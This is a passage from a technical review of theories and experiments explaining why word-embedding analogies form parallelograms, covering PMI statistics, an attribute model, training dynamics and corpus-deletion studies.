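- t = log [ p(woman, king) / ( p(woman) p(king) ) ], the dependence between them in the text as a whole

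The starred terms are the same quantities for "man" and "queen". Here is an invented example for the context word "throne":

| Quantity | "woman" and "king" | "man" and "queen" | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "throne" near both words | 1.0% | 1.1% | log(1.1/1.0) = 0.10 |
| Joint occurrence near "throne", relative to independence | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | log(1.5/1.2) = 0.22 |
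| Joint occurrence in all text, relative to independence | 3 times | 2 times | −log(3/2) = −0.41 |

The errors add up to −0.09, so "queen" has a slightly lower PMI with "throne" than the arithmetic predicts.

The example also shows why offsets can be more accurate than sums. If a single word paraphrased "woman" and "king", the dependence error in the sum of their vectors would be log 1.5 − log 3 = −0.69, and nothing would cancel it. In the analogy, the similar dependence between "man" and "queen" cancels most of that error, leaving −0.18. Allen and Hospedales give an extreme case, "man is to king as man is to king", where the dependence terms are usually nonzero but cancel completely.

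To get from PMI values to word vectors, they assume that compressing the PMI table approximately preserves sums. Compression preserves sums exactly if a least-squares fit produces the vectors, but they do not prove that sums are preserved for skip-gram. They also warn that the arithmetic can work without a true paraphrase, because compression can hide large errors.

The formula holds for any four words, whether or not they form an analogy, so it explains analogies only if the errors are small for real analogies and larger for other words. Allen and Hospedales illustrate this with one plot, based on a small text collection, in which the total error is smaller for "queen" than for the other words shown. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that this is not systematic evidence. The error terms are hard to measure because they depend on three words occurring together, and "woman", "king" and a particular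 context word rarely all appear within a few words of each other.

### A condition on how often the words occur together

Ethayarajh and colleagues start from the geometry of a parallelogram, whose opposite sides have equal lengths. They translate those lengths into a statistic that requires only counts of word pairs, the co-occurrence-shifted PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log [ p(x | y) · p(y | x) ]

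It is high when each word often occurs near the other. Under the assumptions of their result on sums, where λ scales word vectors to context vectors and ρ is every word's probability of occurring in its own context window, the squared distance between two word vectors is

λ‖**x** − **y**‖² = PMI(x, x) + PMI(y, y) − 2 PMI(x, y) = 2 log ρ − csPMI(x, y)

so words with equal csPMI are equally far apart. According to the theorem, "king" − "man" + "woman" = "queen" holds exactly if and only if

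- csPMI(king, queen) = csPMI(man, woman)
- csPMI(king, man) = csPMI(queen, woman)
- the four words' rows in the PMI table lie in one plane

Without the third condition, the four points could satisfy the other two without lying in a single plane. Allen and Hospedales had made this objection to an earlier version of the theory. Even in a plane, the three conditions allow one shape that is not a parallelogram. The pairs (0, 0) → (3, 1) and (1, 1) → (4, 0) have equally long offsets, and their first words are as far apart as their second words. But the offsets are (3, 1) and (3, −1), so the sides cross. The three conditions are therefore necessary for a parallelogram, but they are sufficient only if this crossed shape is also excluded.

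The theorem keeps most of the ratio condition, which involves every context word, because the requirement that the rows lie in a plane also involves every context word. The rest of the theorem's conditions use only a few counts for four words.

To test the theory, Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much csPMI varies between the word pairs of each relation in the Google set. If the theory is right, relations with less variation should be easier. The table shows six of the fourteen relations:

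| Relation | Median co-occurrences per pair | Variance of csPMI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 3,437 | 0.35 | 95% |
| Comparatives | 195 | 1.16 | 87% |
| Past tense | 444 | 1.02 | 65% |
| Cities and states | 4,483 | 2.98 | 74% |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 46 | 1.99 | 50% |
| Currencies | 19 | 4.01 | 9% |

Over all fourteen relations, the correlation between variance and accuracy was −0.70, but it weakens to −0.57 without currencies. Rarity may also partly explain this correlation, because csPMI is hard to estimate from a handful of co-occurrences and the vectors fit rare pairs badly. The accuracy figures come from the standard test, so they also reflect how close the answer is to C. A more direct check compared csPMI with the squared distance between vectors for randomly chosen word pairs. The theory predicts a straight line, but the correlation was 0.50, so a linear fit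 accounts for a quarter of the variation.

One assumption had somewhat better support. Among words that occurred near themselves, a word's probability of doing so had a correlation of 0.83 with its overall frequency.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also give a different explanation for why analogies work despite errors in the dot products. They measured smaller errors for frequent word pairs, and successful analogies mostly involve such pairs. The parallelogram also does not have to be exact, because the answer only has to be the nearest candidate. They suggest that using fewer dimensions helps by adding enough error to destroy accidental parallelograms among rare words, whereas Arora and colleagues claim that it helps by removing error.

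### What the ratio condition leaves unexplained

All these theories trace the parallelogram back to patterns of word co-occurrence, but none explains why those patterns exist. Arora and colleagues assume that the ratios match apart from noise, Allen and Hospedales define an analogy by a match between contexts, and Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that matching ratios and parallel offsets are equivalent. The theories don't predict how closely the ratios match in real text, which is the question Korchinski and colleagues ask.

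These explanations also do not predict how many dimensions the vectors need. Arora and colleagues' noise factor, √(d/n), shrinks as dimensions are removed, which taken alone would favour very short vectors. Yet in Mikolov and colleagues' experiments, CBOW's accuracy more than doubled between 50 and 600 dimensions on the largest text. Very short vectors must therefore lose part of the shared pattern along with the noise, but the theory does not predict at what length this loss outweighs the reduction in noise.

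A third gap is that the ratio condition does not predict the order in which relations appear as dimensions are added. Some relations should need fewer dimensions than others because the eigenvalues are not all equal, but the condition is the same for every relation. Predicting the order would require knowing how each property of a word, such as being female or royal, affects how often other words appear near it. The same knowledge would help explain why "she" should become more common nearby by about the same factor when "king" changes to "queen" as when "man" changes to "woman".

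## A model in which words are lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues derive the ratio condition by treating each word as a list of yes/no attributes, such as royal, female and noun. They assume that each attribute affects which words appear nearby, independently of the others. The idea comes from psychology experiments in which people describe a word by listing its features.

The model represents each word as a list of d numbers, one for each attribute, with +1 if the word has the attribute and −1 if it lacks it. With two attributes, royal and female, "man" is (−1, −1), "woman" is (−1, +1), "king" is (+1, −1) and "queen" is (+1, +1). The initial version of the model has a word for every one of the 2ᵈ possible lists.

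Each attribute k has a strength sₖ between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, half of all words have each attribute. Agreeing on attribute k then multiplies how often two words occur together by 1 + sₖ, and disagreeing multiplies it by 1 − sₖ. The ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence is the product of these factors:

M(i, j) = p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_d

The logarithm of M is the PMI. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and disagree on gender, so if both strengths are 0.5, M is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But in real text the two words appear together more often than chance. The model can reproduce this with more attributes, because the two words agree on nearly all of them.

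The ratio condition now holds exactly. Changing a word from male to female makes every female context word more common nearby by a factor of (1 + s)/(1 − s), and every male context word less common by the same factor. For s = 0.5, the factor is 3. It doesn't depend on the word's other attributes, so "she" becomes more common by the same factor when "king" changes to "queen" as when "man" changes to "woman".

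Few words are royal, so the model also allows for rare attributes. If a fraction p of words have the attribute and q = p/(1 − p), the factor is 1 + s for two words that have it, 1 − qs for two that disagree, and 1 + q²s for two that lack it. With p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, these are 1.9, 0.9 and 1.01. Sharing a rare attribute therefore raises the factor much more than sharing its absence.

### Why the PMI gives exact parallelograms

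Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term for each attribute. Let a and b be the two words' values for attribute k. The term has at most three different values: one if both words have the attribute, one if neither does, and one if they disagree. A formula with three constants can therefore always reproduce it:

log fₖ = δₖ + ηₖ(a + b) + γₖab

If we fix the second word, j, then b is a constant, and the term for each attribute is a number plus a multiple of a. Each column of the PMI table is the sum of these terms, so it is an affine function of the attributes of the row word i, meaning a constant plus a fixed multiple of each attribute.

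The embeddings inherit this property. If v is an eigenvector of the PMI table with eigenvalue λ, the coordinate of word i along it is √λ · v(i). By the definition of an eigenvector,

v(i) = (1/λ) Σ PMI(i, j) v(j)

where the sum runs over all words j. This is a weighted sum of the table's columns, and a weighted sum of affine functions is affine. Every embedding therefore has the form

**w**(i) = **t** + a₁**u**₁ + … + a_d**u**_d

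where a₁ to a_d are the attributes of word i, and the vectors **t** and **u**₁ to **u**_d are the same for all words. "King" and "queen" differ only in the sign of the gender term, so their offset is twice the gender vector, and so is the offset between "man" and "woman". The parallelogram is exact whatever the strengths are. The formula also implies that the PMI table has at most d + 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so a few dimensions can hold all its structure even if the vocabulary is huge.

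Because of the constant vector **t**, the model explains offsets without guaranteeing that sums such as "Germany" + "capital" work.

### A four-word example in which M fails

Some embedding methods factorise M itself instead of its logarithm. With two attributes and both strengths at 0.5, M is a table of sixteen entries:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
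| woman | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| king | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| queen | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

M and the PMI table have the same four eigenvectors, but with different eigenvalues:

| Eigenvector | man | woman | king | queen | Eigenvalue of M | Eigenvalue of PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1.15 |
| Royal | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.20 |
| Female | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2.20 |
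| Royal × female | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last eigenvector holds the product of the two attributes. It is +1 for "man" and "queen", whose attributes have the same sign, and −1 for "woman" and "king". A product is not affine, and it spoils the parallelogram. To get the embeddings from M, divide each eigenvector by its length, which is 2, and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue:

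| Word | Constant | Royal | Female | Royal × female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.5 |
| woman | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 | −0.5 |
| king | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.5 |
| queen | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| king − man + woman | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.5 |

The first three coordinates of the result match "queen", but the last is off by 2. The result is 2.0 away from "queen" and only about 1.73 away from "king" and from "woman", so "queen" is not the nearest word. The standard analogy test would still count the answer as correct, because it excludes the question words, which leaves "queen" as the only candidate.

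Dropping the last coordinate makes the answer exact. Using the PMI does too, because the product then has an eigenvalue of zero and doesn't enter the embeddings. The constant eigenvector of the PMI table has a negative eigenvalue, which the embeddings can't reproduce because a vector's dot product with itself is never negative. Leaving out this eigenvector doesn't affect the analogy, since it would only add a coordinate with the same value for every word.

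Repeating the calculation with other strengths shows that M also gives the right answer, even with all four coordinates, if both attributes have strengths below 1/3. As the strengths decrease, the eigenvalue of the product shrinks faster than the eigenvalues of the attributes themselves, because it is proportional to the two strengths multiplied together.

With more attributes, M has eigenvectors for products of two, three and more of them. Eight attributes give 8 eigenvectors for single attributes and 28 for pairs. If all the strengths are similar and small, the single attributes have larger eigenvalues than the pairs, so an embedding with d + 1 dimensions contains no products. If the strengths vary, a pair can have a larger eigenvalue than a single attribute. For example, the product of two attributes with strengths 0.9 and 0.8 has a strength of 0.72, so an embedding made from M includes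 it before an attribute with a strength of 0.3.

Korchinski and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with eight attributes. When they drew the strengths at random between 0 and 1, analogy accuracy was 100% for embeddings made from the PMI with at least eight dimensions, but typically never reached 100% for embeddings made from M.

### Accuracy as dimensions are added

The model also explains why embeddings with few dimensions do badly on analogies. Suppose an embedding includes the constant and royal eigenvectors but not the female one. "Man" and "woman" then lie at the same point, and so do "king" and "queen". The four words still form an exact parallelogram, but it has collapsed to a line segment, so vector arithmetic cannot separate "queen" from "king". A relation becomes solvable only when the embedding has enough dimensions to include the eigenvector of its attribute, and the eigenvectors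 of stronger attributes are included first. Theories based on the ratio condition alone do not predict this order.

Korchinski and colleagues compared the model with co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia for a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They built embeddings with increasing numbers of dimensions from the counts and scored them on the Google test set. Accuracy already emerged at low dimensions, but how it changed as dimensions were added varied between relations. On average, embeddings made from log M were more accurate than those made from M, and the accuracy of the log M embeddings levelled off as dimensions increased. The researchers added 0.01 to M before taking the logarithm to keep it finite for pairs of words that never occur together. They also kept the question words among the candidate answers, which makes their accuracy score stricter than the usual one.

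The model also explains the broad spread of eigenvalues in real text, which Arora and colleagues' even-spread assumption could not. The simulations produce the same spread when attributes differ in strength.

These comparisons test the general shape of the curves. The simulations use random numbers for the strengths. A stricter test would estimate the attributes and strengths of real words from text and use them to predict the accuracy of particular relations.

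### Why noise and missing words do little harm

Real PMI values do not exactly follow any simple formula, so Korchinski and colleagues added a random number with standard deviation σ to each entry of the PMI table. With σ around 1, a typical entry of M is too large or too small by a factor of up to 2.7, yet the analogies could still reach excellent accuracy.

The reason is that an attribute affects every pair of words in the vocabulary. Its contributions line up along one eigenvector, so its eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words, 2ᵈ. Random errors have no common direction and mostly cancel, so the largest eigenvalue they produce grows only with the square root of that number, as 2σ√(2ᵈ). The table compares the two for attributes of strength 0.5 and σ = 1:

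| Attributes | Words | Eigenvalue of an attribute | Largest eigenvalue of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 141 | 32 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,250 | 128 |

An embedding with few dimensions therefore keeps the attributes and leaves out most of the noise. Dimensions beyond the number of attributes add eigenvectors that contain only noise. Each has little effect, but their combined effect grows, and the analogies start to fail at about √(2ᵈ)/σ dimensions, which is 128 for 4,096 words and σ = 0.5.

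This argument does not cover systematic errors, such as the extra bees and hives near "queen", which a larger vocabulary doesn't wash out.

Missing words are less of a problem. Most combinations of attributes have no word in English, but the proof that PMI embeddings are affine doesn't require them to. Deleting a word from the table removes one row and one column, and the remaining columns are still affine functions of the attributes. Deletions can, however, change how neatly the eigenvectors separate the attributes. If most of the remaining royal words are male, one eigenvector may mix royalty with gender.

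When words go missing at random, such coincidences are small as long as far more words than attributes remain. Korchinski and colleagues tested this with twelve attributes by keeping a random 15% of the 4,096 words, which left about 600 words and removed about 98% of the table, since each entry needs both of its words. They also added some noise, and accuracy was still excellent with twelve or more dimensions. By the same reasoning, removing the co-occurrences of particular pairs, such as "king" and "queen", should change little.

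Many attributes also don't apply to a given word. "Banana", for instance, is neither male nor female. An extended version of the model gives an attribute a third value, 0, when it doesn't apply. Including neutral words adds an eigenvector that separates them from male and female words, but the contrast between male and female still has its own eigenvector.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to attributes with a continuous range, such as the time of year. They attribute the robustness to the same collective effect. The season influences words throughout the vocabulary, so errors in a few entries hardly matter. The months form a circle, however, so the offsets between them are not constant.

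### How training finds the eigenvectors

Skip-gram never computes an eigenvector. It adjusts its vectors in small steps, and it is not obvious that this leads to the same result. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Solvable Dynamics of Self-Supervised Word Embeddings and the Emergence of Analogical Reasoning*, worked out the whole course of training for a simplified version of word2vec. Two of them, Dhruva Karkada and Yasaman Bahri, also worked on the attribute model. Their solution requires four assumptions:

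- The dot products are small, so that a quadratic formula can replace the logarithm of the sigmoid in skip-gram's objective.
- The objective weights word pairs so that an error counts equally for every pair, common or rare.
- The vectors start out very close to zero.
- Training takes infinitely small steps and uses the statistics of the whole text at once.

The simplified model also gives each word a single vector, which it uses both as the input and as the output vector.

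For small x, −log σ(x) is approximately log 2 − x/2 + x²/8. With one negative sample per pair, and leaving out constants, the loss for a pair of words with dot product x becomes

p(i, j) · (x²/4 − x) + p(i) p(j) · (x²/4 + x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best dot product:

x = 2(M − 1)/(M + 1)

This is close to the PMI for pairs that occur together about as often as they would by chance. If M is 4, as for "Germany" and "Berlin" in the first section's table, x is 1.2 and the PMI is 1.39. The two differ most at the extremes, because x stays between −2 and 2, even for pairs that never occur together.

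The difference has a large effect in practice. Karkada and colleagues trained 200-dimensional vectors on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and gave them the Google test with the question words excluded. They also compressed three tables directly to 200 dimensions by least squares:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Training with the simplified objective | 65.1% |
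| Direct compression of the table of x | 66.3% |
| Direct compression of PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Direct compression of PMI | 8.4% |

The last row seems to contradict the attribute model, in which the PMI table is ideal. But the model assumes noise-free probabilities, whereas a least-squares fit to a real PMI table has to accommodate extreme values. Adding 0.01 to M, as in the Wikipedia comparison, limits how negative these values can become. Karkada and colleagues add that word2vec, with only 200 dimensions, never gets close to the full PMI table, so compressing that table afterwards poorly predicts the embeddings that training produces.

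In the attribute model, the table of x gives nearly exact parallelograms. In the four-word example, its eigenvalues are 1.97 for each attribute and 0.14 for their product. The point "king" − "man" + "woman" lies 0.75 from "queen" and 1.45 from both "king" and "woman", so "queen" is the nearest word even when the question words are allowed as answers.

### One eigenvector after another

Under the four assumptions, training finds the eigenvectors of the table of x one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue. Suppose that the embeddings begin with a tiny variance v₀ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. At first, the variance grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to λ. It then levels off at λ. The time it takes to get halfway is

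τ = (1/λ) · log(λ/v₀)

apart from a constant that is the same for all eigenvectors. The next table shows the variance along three eigenvectors with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, all starting from 0.0001:

| Eigenvalue | Time 2.65 | Time 4.95 | Time 9.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

When the second direction is half learned, the first is complete and the third has barely started to form. The embeddings therefore gain one dimension at a time until they have used every dimension available. A small model ends up with the same leading eigenvectors that a large model has partway through training, so stopping early has much the same effect as using shorter vectors.

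Vectors initialized at random do not at first point along the eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues argue that the vectors align with the eigenvectors early in training, while the vectors are still tiny. The researchers leave a rigorous proof to future work.

The predicted growth curves matched the simplified model closely, even when it trained with ordinary step sizes on random batches of text. They match real word2vec less closely, because its directions mix somewhat during training. To find out why, Karkada and colleagues changed one feature of word2vec at a time on a smaller text of 41 million words. Replacing the objective with the quadratic formula hardly affected how the directions grew. The separation into clean steps came from weighting word pairs equally. Word2vec only approximates this weighting, by discarding many common words and drawing its negative samples from a flattened distribution,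 so its steps overlap.

The final vectors are nevertheless similar. In both models, the three strongest directions correspond to common Wikipedia topics: biography (with names such as "david" and "jones"), government and geography, in that order. Word2vec's eleventh direction concerns warfare, with words such as "enemy" and "artillery". By the hundredth direction, the nearest words no longer have an obvious theme.

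### Which relations appear first

A relation should appear early if its offset lies mostly along the strongest eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues tested this by training models of different sizes and scoring each relation in the Google set separately. Accuracy on each relation stayed below 5% up to a critical number of dimensions and then improved steadily. That number varied widely between relations.

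The critical size can be predicted from the co-occurrence statistics and a list of the relation's word pairs, without training a model. The method computes the embeddings that the theory predicts, replaces each pair's offset with a random vector that has the same mean and covariance as the relation's offsets, and counts how often the arithmetic still finds the right word. This gives a numerical prediction but no simple rule such as "grammar before geography". The onset is sudden partly because the scoring gives no credit for a near miss. With a smoother score, performance improved gradually.

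In the attribute model, the gender offset can lie along a single eigenvector. Karkada and colleagues found that a typical real offset is concentrated on a handful of strong eigenvectors, with the rest spread over many others. For pairs such as "going" and "went", many of the dominant eigenvectors concern history or change over time, which fits a relation about tense.

Within each relation, the offsets behave like one shared vector plus random noise. To measure how strong the shared vector is relative to the noise, Karkada and colleagues tabulated the dot products between all the offsets of a relation. This table has one large eigenvalue, which comes almost entirely from the average offset, and many smaller ones whose distribution resembles that of a random matrix. If the offsets were identical, it would have only one nonzero eigenvalue. The researchers divided the largest eigenvalue by the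 average of the nonzero ones to get a signal-to-noise ratio.

This ratio first rises as dimensions are added, because the strong eigenvectors contain much of the shared vector, and later falls, because the weak ones contribute mostly noise. Relations whose ratio peaked higher also tended to have higher accuracy. This partly answers the question of how many dimensions an analogy needs, which the noise-reduction theory of Arora and colleagues left open.

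Accuracy often stays high after the ratio has fallen. In "France is to Paris as Japan is to what?", extra dimensions move the predicted point further from "Tokyo", but they also move it further from the other words, so "Tokyo" remains the nearest. Vectors with many dimensions can therefore score well even when the four words form a poor parallelogram, as Fournier and colleagues also found when they compared offsets directly.

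### Where the attribute model breaks down

Karkada and colleagues warn that explanations of analogies risk being circular without an accepted statistical definition of an analogy. The attribute model defines an analogy as four words whose lists of attributes form a parallelogram. But it also assumes that attributes act independently, and the ratio condition follows directly from that assumption. Its own contribution is to predict how the analogies depend on the number of dimensions, the choice of table and the amount of noise.

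Words with several senses, such as Korchinski and colleagues' example "bank", violate the model's assumptions. Suppose that "loan" is 8 times as common as expected by chance near the financial sense and half as common near the river sense, and that the two senses are equally frequent. The ratio for "bank" is then the average, 4.25, which gives a PMI of 1.45, whereas the average of the two senses' PMI values is 0.69. Because the model adds logarithms but mixing senses averages probabilities, there may be no single list of attributes that fits the word.

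Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that attributes may also form hierarchies. Tense applies only to verbs, and being a capital only to places, so one attribute can determine whether another matters, which contradicts the assumption of independence. A milder form of this problem could affect the most famous analogy. If gender influenced the neighbours of royal words more strongly than those of ordinary words, the PMI would again contain a product of the gender and royalty attributes, and the offset from "king" to "queen" would differ from the offset from "man" to "woman".

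## Experiments that alter the training text or test the explanations

Paired words in an analogy, such as "king" and "queen" or "Madrid" and "Spain", often appear in the same sentence. A model might learn their relation from those sentences, or from how each word occurs with thousands of other words, as the theories based on context ratios imply. Researchers can test these explanations by deleting the shared sentences and retraining the model.

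### Separating the words of each pair

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested 26 relations, six from the Google test set and twenty from BATS, using text from a 3-billion-word collection of web pages. For each relation, they deleted every sentence that contained both words of a pair. Deletion also makes the words rarer, so in a second version they replaced each deleted sentence with two others, one containing each word. A stricter version also removed sentences that contained words from different pairs of the same relation, such as "king" and "woman" or "Madrid" and "France".

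The table gives the accuracy of 300-dimensional CBOW vectors in the versions with replacement sentences:

| Relation | Original text | Pairs separated | All words of the relation separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 91.1% | 82.0% | 72.9% |
| Nationalities | 86.4% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Common capitals | 61.7% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| All capitals | 49.4% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| Cities and states | 14.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
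| Currencies | 8.7% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Average of these six | 51.9% | 43.9% | 42.7% |
| Average of 20 BATS relations | 18.3% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

Even in the strict version, the vectors kept 82% of their average accuracy on the Google relations and 87% on BATS. Word2vec can therefore complete analogies with "king" and "queen" without training on sentences that contain both words.

Accuracy on the relation with all capitals fell by about a third, but the right answer often stayed near the top of the ranking. For "Australia is to Canberra as Spain is to what?", the top two answers were "Barcelona" and "Valencia", and "Madrid" came fifth. The vectors apparently still encoded which cities are Spanish, but less about which one is the capital. Part of the loss may come from removing other words in the deleted sentences. A sentence that names both Madrid and Spain is more likely than most to contain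 "capital" or "government", and the replacement sentences may not make up for this.

Losing text can also lower accuracy more than losing pairs. For famous people and their occupations, such as "Plato : philosopher", strict deletion cut accuracy from 45% to 12%, but only to 35% with replacement sentences. For opposites such as "before : after", strict deletion with replacement raised accuracy from 28% to 35%, so direct co-occurrence may sometimes lower accuracy.

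If the shared sentences were the main source of the analogies, performance should have dropped most on questions whose pairs appear together unusually often. The average correlation across the Google relations was only 0.11, although it reached 0.32 for family words.

Skip-gram depended on the shared sentences somewhat more than CBOW did. On Wikipedia, strict deletion without replacement lowered skip-gram's average on the Google relations from 60.0% to 45.6%, and CBOW's from 59.0% to 52.5%.

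Chiang and colleagues excluded the question words from the possible answers, so some of the remaining accuracy may come from near neighbours rather than parallel offsets. They also left out plurals, verb forms and most other grammatical relations, which show the strongest evidence of shared offsets.

### Why the missing entries matter so little

Korchinski and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the test, which included grammatical relations and kept the question words among the possible answers. They altered the PMI table of Wikipedia instead of the text. For each relation in the Google set, they changed only the entries for its word pairs to zero, then computed new embeddings. A PMI of zero means that two words occur together as often as chance predicts, so this is a milder change than deleting every joint occurrence. They report a minimal loss of accuracy, which they show as curves without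 giving numbers.

Their explanation is that the removed entries are too few to move the leading eigenvectors. Take the attribute model with twelve attributes of strength 0.5. It has 4,096 words, so the PMI table has almost 17 million entries. Each word has exactly one partner that differs from it only in gender, and removing these pairs changes one entry in each row. Since the two words agree on eleven attributes and disagree on one, every removed entry has the value

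11 × log 1.5 + log 0.5 = 3.77

The table of changes has one change per row, so multiplying a vector by it only rearranges the vector's coordinates and scales them by 3.77. Therefore no eigenvalue can shift by more than 3.77, which is small compared with the eigenvalue of gender, about 2,250. An attribute that affected the neighbours of only a few words would have a small eigenvalue, and this limit would not rule out a large relative change in it.

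In simulations with eight attributes, Korchinski and colleagues removed the pairs for either the strongest or the weakest attribute. Accuracy still reached 100% at eight dimensions, and analogies involving the affected attribute did about as well as the others. But the removal created some weak, noisy eigenvectors, so analogies failed in embeddings with many more dimensions.

In a similar experiment, Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from a Wikipedia co-occurrence table of 25,000 words. They left out "May", which is also a common verb. The other months still formed a circle in calendar order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. They then tried a much smaller table containing only the months and some highly seasonal words, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of these words was enough to recover the order of the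 months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

### Parallelograms in the raw counts

Torii, Maeda and Hidaka (2024), in *Distributional hypothesis as isomorphism between word-word co-occurrence and analogical parallelograms*, asked whether the parallelograms come from the text or from the training algorithm. They counted co-occurrences in 2.9 billion words of Wikipedia, made several kinds of vectors from the counts, and evaluated them on the Google test. They limited the vocabulary to 1,487 words, including all 905 in the test, to keep the calculations feasible. The small vocabulary makes the test easier because there are few wrong answers to choose from.

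| Vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw counts | below 6% |
| Logarithms of the counts | about 40% |
| Logarithms of the counts, compressed to 300 dimensions | 61% |
| PMI, negative values set to zero | 54% |
| Word2vec with negative sampling, trained on text simulated from the counts | 38% |
| Word2vec without negative sampling, trained on the counts | 56–60% |

The largest improvement comes from taking logarithms. The definition of PMI suggests why, since it rearranges to

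log n(w, c) = PMI(w, c) + log n(w) + log n(c) − log N

Subtracting the vector of "queen" from that of "king" cancels the last two terms and leaves the PMI offset plus log [ n(king) / n(queen) ], which is the same number in every coordinate. The logarithms of the counts therefore contain nearly the same offsets as the PMI table.

Torii and colleagues conclude that the structure is mainly in the text and that negative sampling is not essential to it. Word2vec trained on all of Wikipedia scored 75% on the same questions, so the algorithm or the larger vocabulary may still help.

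They also built a corpus of 24 three-word sentences, such as "king live palace". Its eight subjects differ in sex, royalty and number. Each subject appears in three sentences, one for each attribute. For example, male subjects "wear tie" and female subjects "wear dress". No two subjects share a sentence, yet when all 24 sentences are equally likely, the count vectors of the subjects form an exact parallelepiped, the three-dimensional counterpart of a parallelogram. The corpus reproduces the main result of Chiang and colleagues without noise.

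When Torii and colleagues gave the sentences random probabilities, the shape broke, although the same words still occurred together. They proved that the shape is exact if and only if each object is equally likely to appear with each of its four subjects. For example, "tie" must be equally likely to appear with each of the four male subjects. This condition is stricter than the ratio condition because it concerns raw counts. Making "king" rarer in all its sentences would break the shape, even though the words near it would keep the same proportions.

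### Testing the paraphrase account

Allen and Hospedales explain the royal analogy by a paraphrase, in which words near both "woman" and "king" should have the same distribution as words near both "man" and "queen". Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, checked this in text8, a collection of 100 million characters from Wikipedia. They trained skip-gram vectors on the same text, using settings that make the vectors approximate a plain factorisation of the PMI table.

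The account assumes that compressing PMI vectors into word vectors roughly preserves sums. Fournier and Dunbar compared the skip-gram vectors with a linear compression of the PMI table and found an average correlation of 0.64, which they accepted might be good enough.

The paraphrases were a bigger problem. Only 16% of the word sets that the BATS analogies require, such as "king" and "woman", occurred together within a window of five words. The others have no shared contexts to compare. Yet the word vectors, trained with the same window, did about as well on BATS as expected.

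For the sets that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar compared the required paraphrase with the alternatives. They took a set such as "king" and "woman" and ranked all 100 million pairs of the 10,000 most common words by paraphrase error, smallest first. If a small error explained the analogy, "man" and "queen" should be near the top. The average rank of the required pair was between 0.7 million and 52 million, depending on the relation. For regular plurals, the median rank was 1.6 million, which is within the top 2% and much better than a random pair, but more than a million other pairs had smaller errors. Paraphrase error also varied little between relations, whereas accuracy on the analogy test varies greatly.

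Text8 may be too small for a fair test of the paraphrase account. Allen and Hospedales assume that the text and the context window are large enough for any small set of words to occur together. In text8, many of the measured distributions probably rest on a few occurrences, so two sets of words could look different by chance. Fournier and Dunbar also had to replace the logarithm of zero with the logarithm of 10⁻¹⁵, which is −34.5. Their error for regular plurals has a length of 177, and 26 context words that occur near one pair but never near the other would be enough to produce it. They report that the exact constant does not matter. Even if the account held in a larger text, that would not explain why vectors trained on text8 already complete analogies.

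Another possible reply is that the errors are large in the full PMI vectors, which have 71,290 entries here, but mostly disappear when the vectors are compressed to 500 dimensions. However, Allen and Hospedales class such a case as a false positive, so the arithmetic would still work but their explanation would not account for it.

In the strict version of their experiment, Chiang and colleagues deleted every sentence that contained both "woman" and "king" or both "man" and "queen". CBOW still answered 73% of the family questions. More text could not solve the difficulty this raises for the paraphrase explanation, which relies on sentences containing those pairs, because none remained. Ethayarajh and colleagues' theorem has a similar problem because it computes the distance between "king" and "queen" from how often they occur together, which makes the distance infinite if they never do.

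Fournier and Dunbar also doubt that success on the standard analogy test is worth explaining. Allen is more optimistic, because adding the offset does better than choosing the nearest neighbour. On this view, a theory should explain both why the arithmetic often works and why it works much better for some relations than others.

### Which explanations fit the results

The experiments favour explanations in which a relation depends on many context words at once, such as the attribute model and Arora and colleagues' theory. In the latter, thousands of equations determine an offset, so losing a few of them changes little. Removing word pairs does not distinguish between these two theories or test the attribute model's assumption that attributes act independently. A more direct test would weaken the link between gender and context words such as "he" and "she", then measure whether the gender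 offset shrinks.

Ethayarajh and colleagues disagree with Arora and colleagues about whether common or rare words have longer vectors. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) tested the effect of frequency by adding artificial words to a corpus. When the contexts stayed the same, CBOW's vectors grew longer as the words became more frequent. This result fits Arora and colleagues' prediction better, but possibly neither theory explains it. A word's PMI values do not change if it becomes more frequent in the same contexts, so the extra length may come from more training steps.

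### What word counts cannot show about deeper networks

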